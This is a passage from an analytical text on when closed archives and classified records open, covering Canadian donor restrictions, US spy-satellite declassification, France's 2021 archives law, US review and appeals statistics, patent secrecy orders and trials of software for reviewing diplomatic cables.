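The diary was one of the cases that made archivists question how far to rely on donors' wishes. In the mid-1980s the Public Archives of Canada set up a committee on access to private papers. Hyam reported that it provisionally recommended giving every restriction a specific time limit or a review date. The committee also suggested closing highly sensitive papers, such as medical files and very personal writings, for 30 to 75 years from the date of writing, and less sensitive ones for up to 30.

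It counted from the date of writing because private letters usually have dates, but an archivist often cannot tell when the people mentioned in them were born. That would make it hard to apply a rule like the one in Canadian privacy regulations, which let researchers see personal information in government records 110 years after the person's birth.

Under this scheme, a death could still be a reason to open papers early. A researcher could see them before the date if the people whose privacy was at risk had given permission or were known to have died. The committee's condition applied to those people, whether or not the donor was one of them. Under these terms, the diarist's early death would not have shortened the closure, and whether anyone could read the diary sooner would have depended on the family's privacy.

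The committee also wanted agreements to cover the death of whoever controls access. If, for example, researchers need Mr White's permission and he dies, nobody may know whether the papers are open, closed or under an heir's control. The committee offered two model clauses, one passing control to Mr White's wife and the other opening the papers to everyone. Scalia's colleagues faced a larger version of this problem in 2016, when he died without leaving instructions for his papers.

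Donors may not know what their papers contain or whom they could hurt, so the committee asked archivists to discuss this before accepting a gift and to refuse the gift if they and the donor could not agree. One archive had already turned down papers about a professional dispute because the donor insisted on opening them immediately and some of the letters might have been libellous. The committee allowed archivists to add restrictions later if the donor was no longer available, as had happened with the diary, but wanted them to find sensitive material at the time of the gift. It recognised that archivists would often fail to do so because archives lack the staff to read every page.

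## Openings tied to the end of a programme or of operational use

Some records are sensitive because of a project rather than a person. Suppose a county council needs to buy thirty farms for a road and lists the highest price it will pay for each. A farmer who saw the list would ask for that price, so the council keeps the list secret. Once the council has bought the last farm, no seller can use the figures, so an archive can open the list without waiting a set number of years.

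Completion works well as a trigger here because the last purchase is a definite event with a public record, and because the council no longer needs the prices. If it were planning a second road and meant to value land in the same way, the next farmers could see from the old list what to expect, so finishing the first road would not make the list harmless.

When a satellite stops flying or a military base shuts, its methods and designs often carry on in whatever replaced it. Governments may therefore still have reason to keep the military and intelligence records closed after a programme ends.

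### American spy satellites

Corona, an American programme that photographed large areas from orbit, flew its first successful mission in August 1960. Two smaller programmes ran alongside it. Argon took pictures for mapmakers, and Lanyard, which launched only three times, took close-ups. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), whose existence the government did not admit until 1992, managed the country's spy satellites.

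Corona's last mission flew in May 1972, and officials seriously considered opening the programme that year. They wanted to show that the United States could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to a new arms control treaty (Richelson 2012, *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations*). They had a film about Corona made for the public, but it was not released until 1995. One obstacle in 1972 was presumably that the government had not yet admitted to using satellites to photograph other countries. President Jimmy Carter first acknowledged this in October 1978. Newer satellites were flying throughout this period.

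On 22 February 1995, President Bill Clinton ordered the release of the three programmes' images. Executive Order 12951, *Release of Imagery Acquired by Space-Based National Intelligence Reconnaissance Systems*, gave officials 18 months to declassify the images and transfer them to the National Archives, with a copy for the United States Geological Survey (USGS). The order therefore set a date for releasing the images long after the programmes had ended.

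Images from every other system were to stay secret "until deemed otherwise by the Director of Central Intelligence", who then headed American intelligence. The director had to review them periodically. For obsolete systems that photographed broad areas and dropped their film to Earth in capsules, the order required a review within five years. For anything else, the director decided whether a system was obsolete and when to review its images. Hernandez reported in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* that there was no plan to declassify current images automatically after a set number of years.

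Under this order, the end of a programme led to a review at most. The table shows how long the public waited after each system stopped. It covers later photographic satellites (Gambit and Hexagon), a radar imaging satellite (Quill) and two systems that picked up radar signals (Grab and Poppy), which were outside the order's scope.

| System | Ended | Opened | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona | 1972 | 1995 | 23 |
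| Argon | 1964 | 1995 | 31 |
| Lanyard | 1963 | 1995 | 32 |
| Grab | 1962 | 1998 | 36 |
| Gambit, first camera system (KH-7) | 1967 | 2002 | 35 |
| Hexagon, mapping camera | 1980 | 2002 | 22 |
| Poppy | 1977 | 2005 | 28 |
| Gambit, second camera system (KH-8), programme details | 1984 | 2011 | 27 |
| Hexagon, main camera | 1984 | 2011 | 27 |
| Quill | 1964 | 2012 | 48 |

The dates come from Richelson and from USGS's *Declassified Satellite Imagery*, and each gap is the difference between the two years. Richelson's list differs slightly for Argon and KH-7, and counts Hexagon from a launch that failed in 1986. It also gives Quill a gap of 38 years, apparently a mistake, since Quill's only launch was in December 1964 and the NRO opened the programme in July 2012.

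The end of a programme was not enough to open its archive. The archives of these systems all stayed closed for at least 22 years after the systems stopped, and half stayed closed for more than 30. They also did not open in the order the systems had ended. Lanyard stopped nine years before Corona, but their archives opened at the same time. Quill's archive stayed closed longest, although Quill had only one launch.

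The government's treatment of Hexagon's two cameras suggests that officials were still protecting the satellites' more detailed images. Hexagon's main camera showed details two to four feet across, while the mapping camera that many of the satellites also carried showed only details of 20 to 30 feet. In 1997 the NRO's director, Keith Hall, proposed opening the images and technical details of both Gambit and Hexagon. Some officials objected that the best pictures were sharper than any that the next generation of commercial satellites would produce, and some opposed releasing any pictures of targets in Israel. In 2002 the government opened Hexagon's mapping images and the KH-7 images other than those of Israel. It kept the main camera's images closed, and censors removed them from an official history by Burnett.

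Sharpness cannot be the whole explanation, because USGS gives the KH-7 images the same resolution of two to four feet. Another concern was that the records described methods that somebody might still be using, and so could reveal details of newer equipment. In 2011 the NRO told Congress that it was about to open most programme details of Gambit and Hexagon but would continue to protect facts about "follow-on systems".

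But some of the delay had little to do with sensitivity. The directors of the NRO and the National Security Agency agreed in 1997 that Poppy was a good candidate for opening, but it did not open until 2005. Grab, its predecessor, opened in 1998 because the Naval Research Laboratory, which had built both, wanted to display it at the laboratory's 75th anniversary. Gambit and Hexagon opened for the NRO's 50th anniversary. A 2009 Freedom of Information Act request led to the opening of Quill, after the NRO learned that it could not legally keep the programme classified. These events determined when officials made a decision, and nothing suggests that the anniversaries affected how sensitive the records were.

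The government could also open part of a programme before it ended. In March 1973 the Air Force released data from weather satellites that were still flying, so that civilian forecasters could use the data. John McLucas, then director of the NRO, had suggested a cover story in which the earlier secret launches were research and development and the next launch was the first operational one. Other officials questioned this story. McLucas then agreed to release the data and attribute them only to a classified military space programme. The Air Force could separate the useful data from what had to stay secret, so it did not need to wait for the satellites to be retired.

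Declassification alone did not give readers access to the images. *Some Historical Intelligence Satellite Imagery Declassified* (Aftergood, 2012) reports that in 2011 the NRO released a large volume of documents without the associated images, which another agency held. A handful of images followed in January 2012. According to the USGS page on Hexagon, officials declassified almost all the main camera's images in 2011, although another USGS page gives 2012. In 2019, 35 years after the last successful Hexagon flight, the USGS received 14,000 rolls of this film, with more than 670,000 scenes, and then had to put them online.

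The wait held back environmental research as well as military history. USGS's *Declassified Intelligence Satellite Photographs* reports that the 1995 and 2002 releases contain more than 990,000 photographs taken between 1959 and 1980. They show the Earth's surface before and during the early years of civilian satellite photography, which makes them useful for studying environmental change. Researchers could have used them decades earlier if each programme's images had been opened when the programme ended.

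### The French law of 2021

The American order left the link between obsolescence and opening to an official's judgement, but France wrote it into its archives law on 30 July 2021, four weeks after the Conseil d'État struck down the requirement for a declassification stamp. The change keeps some records closed beyond 50 years for as long as the things they describe remain in use, whether or not the records were ever classified.

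Chastagner (2021), in *Actualités juridiques*, a culture ministry presentation to archivists, quotes the new provisions:

| Records more than 50 years old | Closure ends when |
|---|---|
| Technical characteristics of military sites, civil nuclear sites, large dams, embassies, consulates and places of detention | A published act records that the site, or sites with similar characteristics, no longer serve that use |
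| Design of weapons and procedures for using them, for types on a list that the defence minister revises every year | The armed forces stop using them |
| Procedures and technical capabilities of intelligence services | They lose their operational value |
| Organisation, use and protection of the nuclear deterrent | They lose their operational value |

Chastagner counts five categories because the law treats two groups of intelligence services separately. The law directly covers six main services, including the foreign and domestic intelligence agencies. It covers other services only if intelligence is their principal work and the government names them in a decree.

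In its answer to Larive, the armed forces ministry defended the government's position by arguing that nobody can presume these records will have stopped being sensitive by a preset date. It said that opening them too early could reveal weaknesses to people hostile to France, endanger intelligence officers and make their services less effective.

The age of a building's plans is a poor guide to whether they are safe to release, because structures such as dams are built to last. The plans of a dam from 1960 would have reached the 50-year limit in 2010, but if the dam still held back a reservoir, someone planning to attack it could learn as much from them as in 1960. Tying release to the end of use matches the risk more closely. It can also benefit readers, since the plans of a site that closes within 50 years are not withheld past the limit.

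For weapons, the end of operational use matches the end of the danger less closely. The Sénat's culture committee, which examined the bill in June 2021, described this category as covering records that could help someone disable defensive weapons or copy military equipment. The first danger may well end when the forces retire a weapon, but the second can remain, because a group may still want to copy a missile that the French army no longer uses. The clause also depends only on use by French forces, although a foreign buyer may keep using a weapon after France has retired it.

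### Similar facilities

Even after a building closes, the law can keep its plans from the public while facilities with similar characteristics remain in use. The Sénat's committee explained that this protects working buildings of the same design.

For example, two prisons might be built from the same drawings in 1965, with one closing in 2010 and the other in 2050. The drawings reach their 50-year limit in 2015. If the rule depended only on the first prison's closure, anyone could then study the locks and service tunnels of a prison that still holds inmates. The clause keeps the drawings closed until 2050.

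This solves the problem of the second road, but at a price. The opening date now depends on the last similar building to close, and the expected wait grows with the number of buildings. Suppose each has on average 20 years of use left and, as in the earlier example of exponential lifetimes, the chance of closing in any year stays the same. If the buildings close independently, the average wait for the last of *n* buildings is:

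**20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) years**

The average wait is 20 years for one building, about 46 for five and about 59 for ten. Real buildings don't close independently. A ministry may retire a whole design at once, which would shorten the wait. It may also construct new buildings to an old design, which could lengthen a wait that has already begun.

The statute's wording is also imprecise. It refers to the end of use of the facilities concerned "or" of similar ones, and only the explanation makes clear that one closure is not meant to be enough. It doesn't define how similar two buildings must be. An archivist might easily find the published act for a closed prison, but would also need to know where else the state had used the same locks or walls, and a list of those places could itself be sensitive.

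### Who decides that a method has lost its value

The critics mainly objected that the new closures had no end date and that the agencies they protected would decide when to end them. The Sénat's committee accepted that the records deserved special care but objected to what it called sliding periods, because Parliament would no longer set the length of closure, even though access to public archives is a constitutional right. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws against the constitution, recognised that right in 2017 and allows limits on it only if they are justified and proportionate.

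The phrase "operational value" gave the agencies the most discretion. The bill set no standard for judging when a procedure had lost it, and the committee expected different ministries to develop different practices. The ministry's answer to Larive, published in December 2021, was more specific. An intelligence method loses its operational value when somebody reveals it or the service voluntarily abandons it, and a record about nuclear deterrence loses it when the state abandons the doctrine or procedure concerned.

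These are better tests than the bare phrase, though they come from a ministerial answer, not the statute. An outsider could sometimes show that a method had become public, but it is much harder to check whether a service has abandoned one, because the service may be the only body that knows. The CIA relied on this kind of internal knowledge when it told a court that its officers still used secret-writing methods from the First World War.

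The committee also saw a real danger that archives would get no reply when they asked whether a file could be opened. An archivist with a file more than 50 years old has to work out whether it falls into one of the categories, find the office now responsible, and ask whether the record has lost the value that justified its protection. That office may have merged or disappeared. If the file concerns a building, the office that decides when to stop using the building may not be the one that wrote the file. The law sets no date after which an archive can treat the lack of a reply as permission.

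The government pointed to several safeguards in its answer to Untermaier. A court can fully review a refusal of early access. The judge can see the document and, if it is classified, consult an independent commission on defence secrets. Archives must also tell readers how long records are closed and that they can request early access. When the closure depends on an event, though, an archive can often name the event but not give its date.

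Suing for access to a file is also demanding. A reader can first appeal to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs, an independent body that gives opinions on refusals. The commission warned the Sénat's committee that it would struggle to balance the interests involved, because archives do not send it the disputed documents.

### How much the extension covers

The defence ministry's historical service told the Sénat's committee that the extensions might affect about 10 percent of its archives, or roughly 60,000 documents from 1940 to 1970. The committee expected a slightly smaller share at the National Archives. The government called the categories "residual" and said the overwhelming majority of classified documents would open automatically at 50 years.

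Both descriptions can be true, since one document in ten is a small minority but might include most of the files important to a historian of nuclear strategy or wartime intelligence. The figure of 60,000 implies a total of about 600,000 documents, whereas Kervran had put the number affected by the declassification stamp at several tens of millions. The historical service was probably counting files or boxes, each of which can hold hundreds of papers.

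Almost all the records in that estimate were already over 50 years old when the law took effect. The committee nevertheless said that the extensions were not retroactive, because the law exempted some older records. Collections that the state had opened early stayed open, including those on people who disappeared in the Algerian war and the presidential papers on Rwanda. Records over 50 years old were also exempt if nobody had ever classified them or an authority had formally declassified them.

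That left out old documents that still carried a stamp, which the Conseil d'État's ruling of 2 July 2021 had just opened. Under the law's wording, a stamped 1960 plan of a base still in use could therefore have been open for most of July and closed again in August. The committee also wanted assurances for old records that agencies had not yet transferred, and for any French archives that might turn up abroad, as those of a Masonic organisation had in Russia.

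### The several endings of a reactor

The French rule for facilities depends on a published act, so it should be easy to check whether the trigger has occurred. But the act can record the wrong event, as with Zoé, France's first nuclear reactor. According to the Sénat committee, operators stopped the reactor in 1976 and the state decommissioned it in 1978, but dismantling was not due to finish until 2034.

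The 50-year closure period for a design document from 1950 ran out in 2000, by which time the reactor had stopped and the state had decommissioned it. If either of those events counts as the end of use, the document gets no extension, provided that no similar reactor is running. If use ends only when dismantling is complete, the document stays closed until 2034, which is 34 years longer.

The committee used Zoé to argue that the government's rule could open records too early. Zoé's technology was primitive, but it might help a hostile group start a nuclear programme, so the committee thought it would be safer to keep records closed until dismantling, if that came after the end of use.

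That conclusion doesn't follow from the danger the committee described. A group that could learn to build a reactor from Zoé's plans could learn just as much after the reactor was dismantled. Dismantling matters if the danger is an attack on the site or the theft of material from it. If the danger is that someone will copy the design, no date in Zoé's history ends it, because it depends on what the plans add to what a capable engineer can already find out.

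### Two limits that Parliament did not adopt

In May 2021, members of the National Assembly proposed limiting the extensions so that no closure would last more than 100 years from the date of the document or of the latest document in its file (Cariou, Villani and colleagues, 2021, *Amendement no CL207*). They argued that the bill closed records indefinitely and let the agencies that produced them decide when to open them, although a 1979 law had reserved that decision for Parliament.

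The amendment grew out of discussions with the archivists' association, an association of contemporary historians and the group campaigning over the disappeared of the Algerian war. The Assembly rejected it. The government later told Untermaier that it had worked on the law with historians, lawyers and the same archivists' association, but this did not mean that they supported the law.

The Sénat's culture committee proposed a shorter, extendable limit. The four categories would open after 75 years unless the agency that had produced a document identified it and justified keeping it closed. The national archives administration could then extend the closure by ten years at a time, as often as necessary, after hearing from the commission on defence secrets if the document was classified. The committee thought the 25 years between the ordinary limit and the proposed one would give agencies enough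 time to find the few records that still needed protection.

The proposals differ most when a site stays in use for a very long time. Consider a 1960 plan of a naval base that is still operating in 2070:

- Under the law as passed, the plan is still closed in 2070, and nobody has had to look at it.
- Under the 100-year limit, it opens in 2060 while the base is still working.
- Under the committee's proposal, it opens in 2035 unless the navy asks for ten more years, and the navy has to justify its request again in 2045, 2055 and 2065.

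The 100-year limit is simple, but it treats the plan as harmless at a fixed age, which the government said was unsafe. The committee's version answers the government's case better. It would let the navy protect the plan for as long as the base was in use, but a file would not stay closed just because the agency responsible had forgotten about it or no longer existed. The drawback is that agencies would have to search old files before the 75 years were up or risk exposing something dangerous.

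The final law did not include the committee's limit. A joint committee of the two chambers failed to agree on the bill on 9 July, and the Assembly then adopted the archives article unchanged in its new reading, according to a later Sénat report. By then the chambers disagreed mainly about the monitoring of people released from prison. The armed forces ministry says that both chambers eventually passed the archive rules in identical terms.

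### The law in use

The ministry also told Larive that the Conseil constitutionnel had upheld the rules on 30 July 2021. The Journal officiel's text of *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021) cites the council's decision of that date. By the ministry's account, a closure of unknown length can therefore be constitutional. The ruling established that Parliament could write such a rule, but archivists still had to work out what it meant for particular files.

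The first list of weapons, the Ministère des armées' *Arrêté du 10 novembre 2021 désignant les matériels de guerre* (2021), appeared about three and a half months after the law. It includes combat and surveillance aircraft, submarines, frigates, aircraft carriers, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, missiles, encryption systems and systems for cyber operations. Much work remained, because these entries are broad types taken from the rules on arms exports rather than particular models.

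An archivist with a 1965 file on a frigate can see from the list that the extension may apply, but not whether the navy still uses that class of ship. Read literally, the law could keep the file closed until the navy has no frigates at all. The ministry almost certainly did not intend that, but the archivist still has to decide whether, for example, a later frigate with the same sonar counts as continued use. The minister must revise the list every year, which gives the government a regular opportunity to remove types that no longer need protection. The government can also add types, so the next list may cover a file that a reader expects to open at 50 years.

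The official figure of hundreds of thousands of newly opened documents, which FranceArchives repeated in a report on 2021, reflects the end of the declassification stamp. It doesn't show how many files the extensions have kept closed, or for how long.

The government promised an assessment that could show whether tying release to the end of use opens French records or only gives agencies a reason to keep them closed. An instruction on defence secrecy, issued on 9 August 2021, requires the archive administrations to report to an interministerial committee on how they apply the extensions and handle requests for early access to the records concerned. People outside the administration will be able to tell only if they have counts of the files that archivists withheld after 50 years, the offices that failed to reply, and the records that opened because a site had closed or a weapon had left service.

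## Openings that wait for a reviewer's finding

French law keeps some records closed until they lose their operational value, and someone in the agency concerned has to decide when they have. Many closures elsewhere depend entirely on such a review. Most of the evidence on how these reviews work is American, because the United States has run them for decades and published counts of the results.

### Who reviews, and by what standard

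A review can begin because a rule requires it, an official decides to look, or someone outside the agency asks. The White House's December 2009 order on classification allows for all three. Agencies must run a programme to review historically valuable records that they have exempted from automatic opening at 25 years. Officials can open other records early on their own initiative. A member of the public can also request a review if the request describes the document well enough for staff to find it. The agency can decline if it reviewed the same document within the past two years.

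The reviewer usually works for the agency that made the record secret. The official who first classified the information can declassify it if they still hold the same job. So can their successor or supervisor, and others the agency appoints. To stay secret, a record must meet the same test as for classifying it in the first place. Disclosure must be reasonably likely to damage national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

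The agency therefore formally bears the burden of proof, and the requester doesn't have to show that the document is harmless. In practice much of the burden shifts to the requester, because the agency itself decides whether the document meets the test, and a requester who disagrees has to appeal without having seen it. Officials must also presume that information still meeting the test needs protection. In exceptional cases, a senior official may open it anyway if the public interest outweighs the harm, but the order gives nobody a right to challenge that choice in court.

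If nobody reviews a record, the outcome depends on the default. Under the 2009 order, a central office refers a record that contains several agencies' secrets to each of those agencies. An agency that gives no final answer within a year generally loses its claim to secrecy, and its information becomes public. French archivists have no equivalent rule for when a ministry doesn't reply.

### The 1991 sample

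American officials had a much weaker default in the 1980s. Executive Order 12356 (1982) required them to name a date or event for declassification whenever they could. ISOO's *1991 Report to the President* (1992) gives the example of information that stops being sensitive when a project is complete. The official wrote that event on the document, which was then declassified without a review when the project ended. Only an official who could name neither a date nor an event was supposed to use the open-ended marking described earlier, "Originating Agency's Determination Required".

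Officials wrote that phrase on most documents. In 1991 ISOO, the office that oversees government classification, examined 10,533 classified documents, its largest sample in any year. About a fifth of them concerned the Gulf War.

| Instruction on the document | Gulf War | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Originating Agency's Determination Required | 2,042 (96%) | 6,875 (82%) |
| A date or event | 14 (1%) | 962 (11%) |
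| None | 59 (3%) | 581 (7%) |
| Total | 2,115 | 8,418 |

The Gulf War figure is surprising because a military campaign offers many events that could trigger a document's release. An order to move troops next week, for example, loses much of its sensitivity once they have moved. But officers were writing while they planned or fought a war, two-thirds of the documents were cables, and officers could use the standard phrase without thinking ahead.

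Agencies also reported how they had marked their original classification decisions, in which an authorised official decides for the first time that some information needs protection. They made 511,868 of these decisions during the year and set a date or event in 5 percent of them. ISOO thought that 10 to 18 percent could have had one. On that estimate, officials left about 26,000 to 67,000 decisions to a future reviewer when they could have set a date or event themselves.

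ISOO's estimate also implies that for at least 82 percent of decisions, officials could not have named a date or event for declassification. When its analysts went through the documents on other subjects, they found only 89 marked for review that should have had a date or event. Laziness therefore explains only part of the 1991 result. Most of the time, officials did not know when a secret would expire, so they marked it for review instead of guessing.

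### What a ten-year default changed

President Clinton's 1995 order made officials estimate when information could be declassified. It replaced the open-ended phrase with a default of ten years, which the 2009 order keeps. An official who can't name an earlier date or event marks the information for declassification in ten years, unless its sensitivity requires a longer period, which is now usually limited to 25 years.

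The effect was large. The National Archives' *ISOO Releases 30th Annual Report to the President* (2010) puts the share of original decisions set at ten years or less at 67 percent in fiscal year 2009, and it reached 74 percent a year later. The share had fallen as low as 34 percent in one year since 1996, but that was still far above the 5 percent of 1991.

The fifteenfold change in the figures mostly reflects a different default, not an improvement in officials' ability to predict when secrets would expire. An official who had no idea when that would be wrote a date under the new order, instead of the phrase that had kept the secret closed indefinitely under the old one.

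These later figures, like the 1991 figures, combine dates with events, so neither set shows how often officials chose an event. "Ten years or less", for example, includes both a document due to open on a particular day and one due to open when an exercise ends, if the exercise is less than ten years away.

The figures also cover very few of the documents that officials mark as secret. ISOO's *Report to the President* for 2010 shows that agencies made 224,734 original decisions that year and 76.6 million derivative ones, in which somebody reuses secret information in a new document. The new document takes the longest closure among its sources. If an analyst writes a memo from four reports due to open in ten years and one due to open in 25, the memo stays closed for 25 years. The share of documents with a ten-year date could therefore be much lower than 74 percent.

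### How often agencies lose on appeal

Agencies review their own secrets, so they may be too cautious about releasing them. One way to test this is to look at the results when somebody asks for a second review.

Between 1996 and 2010, agencies processed more than 3.4 million pages in response to requests for declassification. They opened 63 percent of the pages completely and 29 percent in part, and refused 8 percent. So in most cases the agency agreed that at least some of what it had been withholding was now harmless. Of the roughly 70,000 pages they reviewed on internal appeal, agencies opened another 18 percent completely and 43 percent in part.

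A requester who still disagrees can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which forced the CIA to release records about invisible ink. Its members represent the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can also vote when the panel considers CIA information. Decisions need only a majority, so one agency cannot block a release.

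The panel has released more than the agency wanted from most of the documents it has ruled on. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) counts more than 2,400 documents ruled on up to fiscal year 2015. The panel released further information from over 1,800 of these, about three-quarters, and opened 694 completely. The table adds figures from ISOO's 2010 report, a presentation by the panel (ISCAP, 2019), and ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

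| Fiscal years | Documents | Opened in full | Opened in part | Agency upheld | Share opened further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2010 | 1,053 | 266 | 424 | 363 | 66% |
| 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

This is fairly strong evidence of excessive caution, because most of the panel's members come from departments that keep secrets themselves, and the panel applies the same standard as the agency. The Defense Department's representative has little reason to underrate the danger of a document, as a historian might.

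People appeal when they expect to win or care a great deal about the document, so appealed cases are not a random sample, and they don't show that agencies are wrong about two-thirds of everything they withhold. Between 1996 and 2010 agencies withheld all or part of about 1.3 million requested pages and processed appeals on about one page for every 18 of those. ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023) found that six people had filed nearly 80 percent of the panel's unresolved appeals. More than half of the unresolved appeals reached the panel because an agency had not answered within a year, so the panel may be making the first decision on a document rather than correcting an agency's.

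Documents also age while an appeal is pending. In fiscal year 2024 the panel fully opened a set of papers about American involvement in Laos in 1961 that had been entirely secret. Judging by its number, 2014-030, the appeal was probably filed in 2014. Both the agency's refusal at the time and the panel's release of the papers ten years later may have been right.

Some caution is also reasonable. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the best single date, that exposing a sensitive record is nine times as bad as needlessly closing a harmless one. A reviewer should then refuse to open any record with more than a one-in-ten chance of still being sensitive. If every refused record had a one-in-five chance, four-fifths of them would be harmless, but each refusal would still have been sensible. The panel's record suggests that agencies are more cautious than this, but a count of harmless records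 in closed files would not prove it.

### Patent secrecy orders

American patent law allows a different test, because agencies have to renew their secrecy orders every year whether or not anybody appeals.

The yearly review replaced an event that everyone could recognise, the end of a war, with a judgement about each invention. During the Second World War, the government kept some patent applications secret under powers that lasted only for the war. By 1951 the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, and peace would have released those inventions automatically. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes this prospect as looming over the Invention Secrecy Act of that year, which made the wartime system permanent. Congress had noticed that inventions useful in war can still be dangerous after a war ends.

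Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen applications and send the worrying ones to a defence or other agency. If the agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order, which stops the inventor from publishing and holds up the patent. According to USPTO's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), each order lasts one year. The office can renew it for up to a year at a time if an agency gives notice that the national interest still requires secrecy.

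An order should lapse if the agency does nothing, so the default favours opening. Yet agencies renew nearly all orders. The 2018 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists (2018) and the later ones from Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 85 | 77 | 5,792 |
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
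| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

From 2020 to 2024 the government lifted 81 orders while keeping about 6,000 in force, or roughly one in 370 each year. If that rate never changed, an average order would last 370 years. At the 2018 rate, which was about five times higher, it would still last 75 years. Each year's total exactly equals the previous year's total plus new orders minus lifted ones, so either no order lapsed because an agency forgot to renew it, or the office counted any such lapse among the orders lifted.

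High renewal rates don't show that the agencies are wrong, since some inventions, such as a warhead design, may need to stay secret for a century. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, and most of these inventions seem to have military uses. Many orders exist only to enforce export controls, and they let people use the technical information fairly widely within the country.

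The numbers do make it possible to say what would have to be true for the reviews to be worthwhile. In the example of the best single date, the loss per record was equal to about 46 years of needless closure. Now replace the date with a yearly review. Suppose that the reviewer never opens a sensitive record and opens a harmless one with probability *q* each year. A harmless record then waits about 1/*q* years, so the review beats the date only if:

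**1/*q* < 46, or *q* > about 2.2%**

This ignores the cost of the reviews. Patent reviewers lift about 0.27 percent of all orders a year. If they lifted 2.2 percent of the orders on harmless inventions each year, those orders would make up about one in eight of the total. If the true share is higher, the reviewers are lifting harmless orders too rarely, and a fixed date would do better in this example. Real inventions may stay sensitive for much longer than the example's 20-year average, which would favor the reviews.

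Outsiders can't estimate the true share because the government keeps its current list of sensitive subjects secret. The latest list they can read, from 1971, includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. Inventors can't see the current list either. They can petition to have an order lifted, but the patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency, and Nestor thinks success is unlikely when the inventor may not know the reason for the order. The patent office expects about five such petitions a year. Private inventors, who have the most to gain from publishing, received only 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, so probably nobody is pressing to end most orders.

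### What a date cannot do

The argument for review is that, unlike a date or an event, it depends on what the record contains. A reviewer can open nine pages of a document and withhold the tenth, whereas a date or an event opens the whole document and usually the whole file. This matters for a large share of disputed records. Up to 2010, the appeals panel opened documents in part more often than it opened them completely or upheld the agency. Opening any of these 424 partly released documents in full would have exposed material the panel considered sensitive, and keeping it closed would have withheld harmless material.

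ISOO describes a recent case on its blog. In March 2026 the panel released parts of a document and kept other parts closed. The document contained photographs and blueprints of places that officials had surveyed for Project Greek Island, the secret Cold War bunker for Congress. The bunker is long out of use, so a rule that opened records when the programme ended would have released everything, including whatever the panel thought could still do harm.

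A reviewer can also notice things that nobody considered when the closure began. The archivist who read the Canadian diary did, and anyone who had looked through the Guatemalan experiment files in time could have. Both cases required someone to read the records, but that person didn't need special expertise.

### More records than reviewers

Governments create secrets much faster than reviewers can read them. In 2010 American agencies reviewed 53 million pages and declassified 29 million. In the same year they made 76.8 million classification decisions, each of which could cover many pages. Much of the recorded growth in these decisions came from better counting of e-mails, chats and web pages, but future reviewers will still have to read those records.

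In June 2023, just before retiring as director of the Information Security Oversight Office, Mark Bradley told the president that the government should abandon its automatic declassification system. Despite the name, agency reviewers still check records for exempt material before the opening date. Bradley warned that the system "cannot keep up with the millions of existing paper records", let alone digital ones, and that most classified digital records would probably never be opened.

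ISOO's latest annual report, for fiscal year 2024, suggests that the problem is getting worse. Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working mainly on declassification, compared with 2,058 employees two years earlier, though the two counts may not be comparable. Only 45 of the 1,384 systematically re-reviewed exempted records. Another 539 handled freedom of information requests, so the public's requests largely determined what reviewers read. The White House began revising the classification rules in June 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of fiscal year 2024.

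The appeals panel has the same difficulty. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019 and was about 1,200 in 2024. That year it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones. If the backlog kept shrinking by 24 appeals a year, clearing it would take about 50 years. In August 2026, the panel released 38 documents from the files of an assistant to J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The newest dated from 1975, and the appeal was numbered 2008-026.

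Bradley wanted the panel to hear the appeals of greatest public interest first. That would help historians of important events, but people requesting documents on obscure subjects might wait forever. Officials would also need to judge a document's importance before judging its sensitivity.

Workload doesn't explain every delay. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) asks for the release of a summary of the intelligence presidents received about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks had wanted its records opened. An official could read the 7,000-word summary in an hour. Several agencies may need to agree to its release, but after more than two decades, unwillingness is a more likely obstacle than a shortage of reviewers.

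### Software that reviews cables

The State Department had more diplomatic cables than its staff could read, so in 2022 it began a trial of artificial intelligence to help review them for declassification. The first cables reviewed this way became public in late 2023, and by June 2024 the software had helped review 450,000. The department has also been testing a tool for freedom of information requests.

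Other agencies are following. In 2025 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security told the Board that it was testing models on real records to find out which were suited to declassification. The CIA also demonstrated several tools. The Board's report and ISOO's give no error rates for any of these trials, so readers cannot tell from them whether the software reviews cables accurately as well as quickly.

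A useful evaluation would need two rates, one for each kind of mistake. Suppose 5 percent of the 450,000 cables, or 22,500, were still sensitive. If the software failed to recognise 2 percent of those, it would release 450 sensitive cables. If it also held back 10 percent of the harmless ones, nearly 43,000 would stay closed unnecessarily. Its overall accuracy would be about 90 percent, lower than the 95 percent for a program that opened everything, including all 22,500 sensitive cables.

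The department could judge the software by how often it agrees with human reviewers, but if those reviewers are too cautious, a program that always agreed with them would be too cautious as well, and would apply their habits to far more records. To check for this, the department could ask the appeals panel, or reviewers from another agency, to examine a random sample of the cables the software withheld. The sample would also show how often agencies withhold harmless records in general, which the results of appeals cannot show.

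## Openings because the information or technology is already available elsewhere

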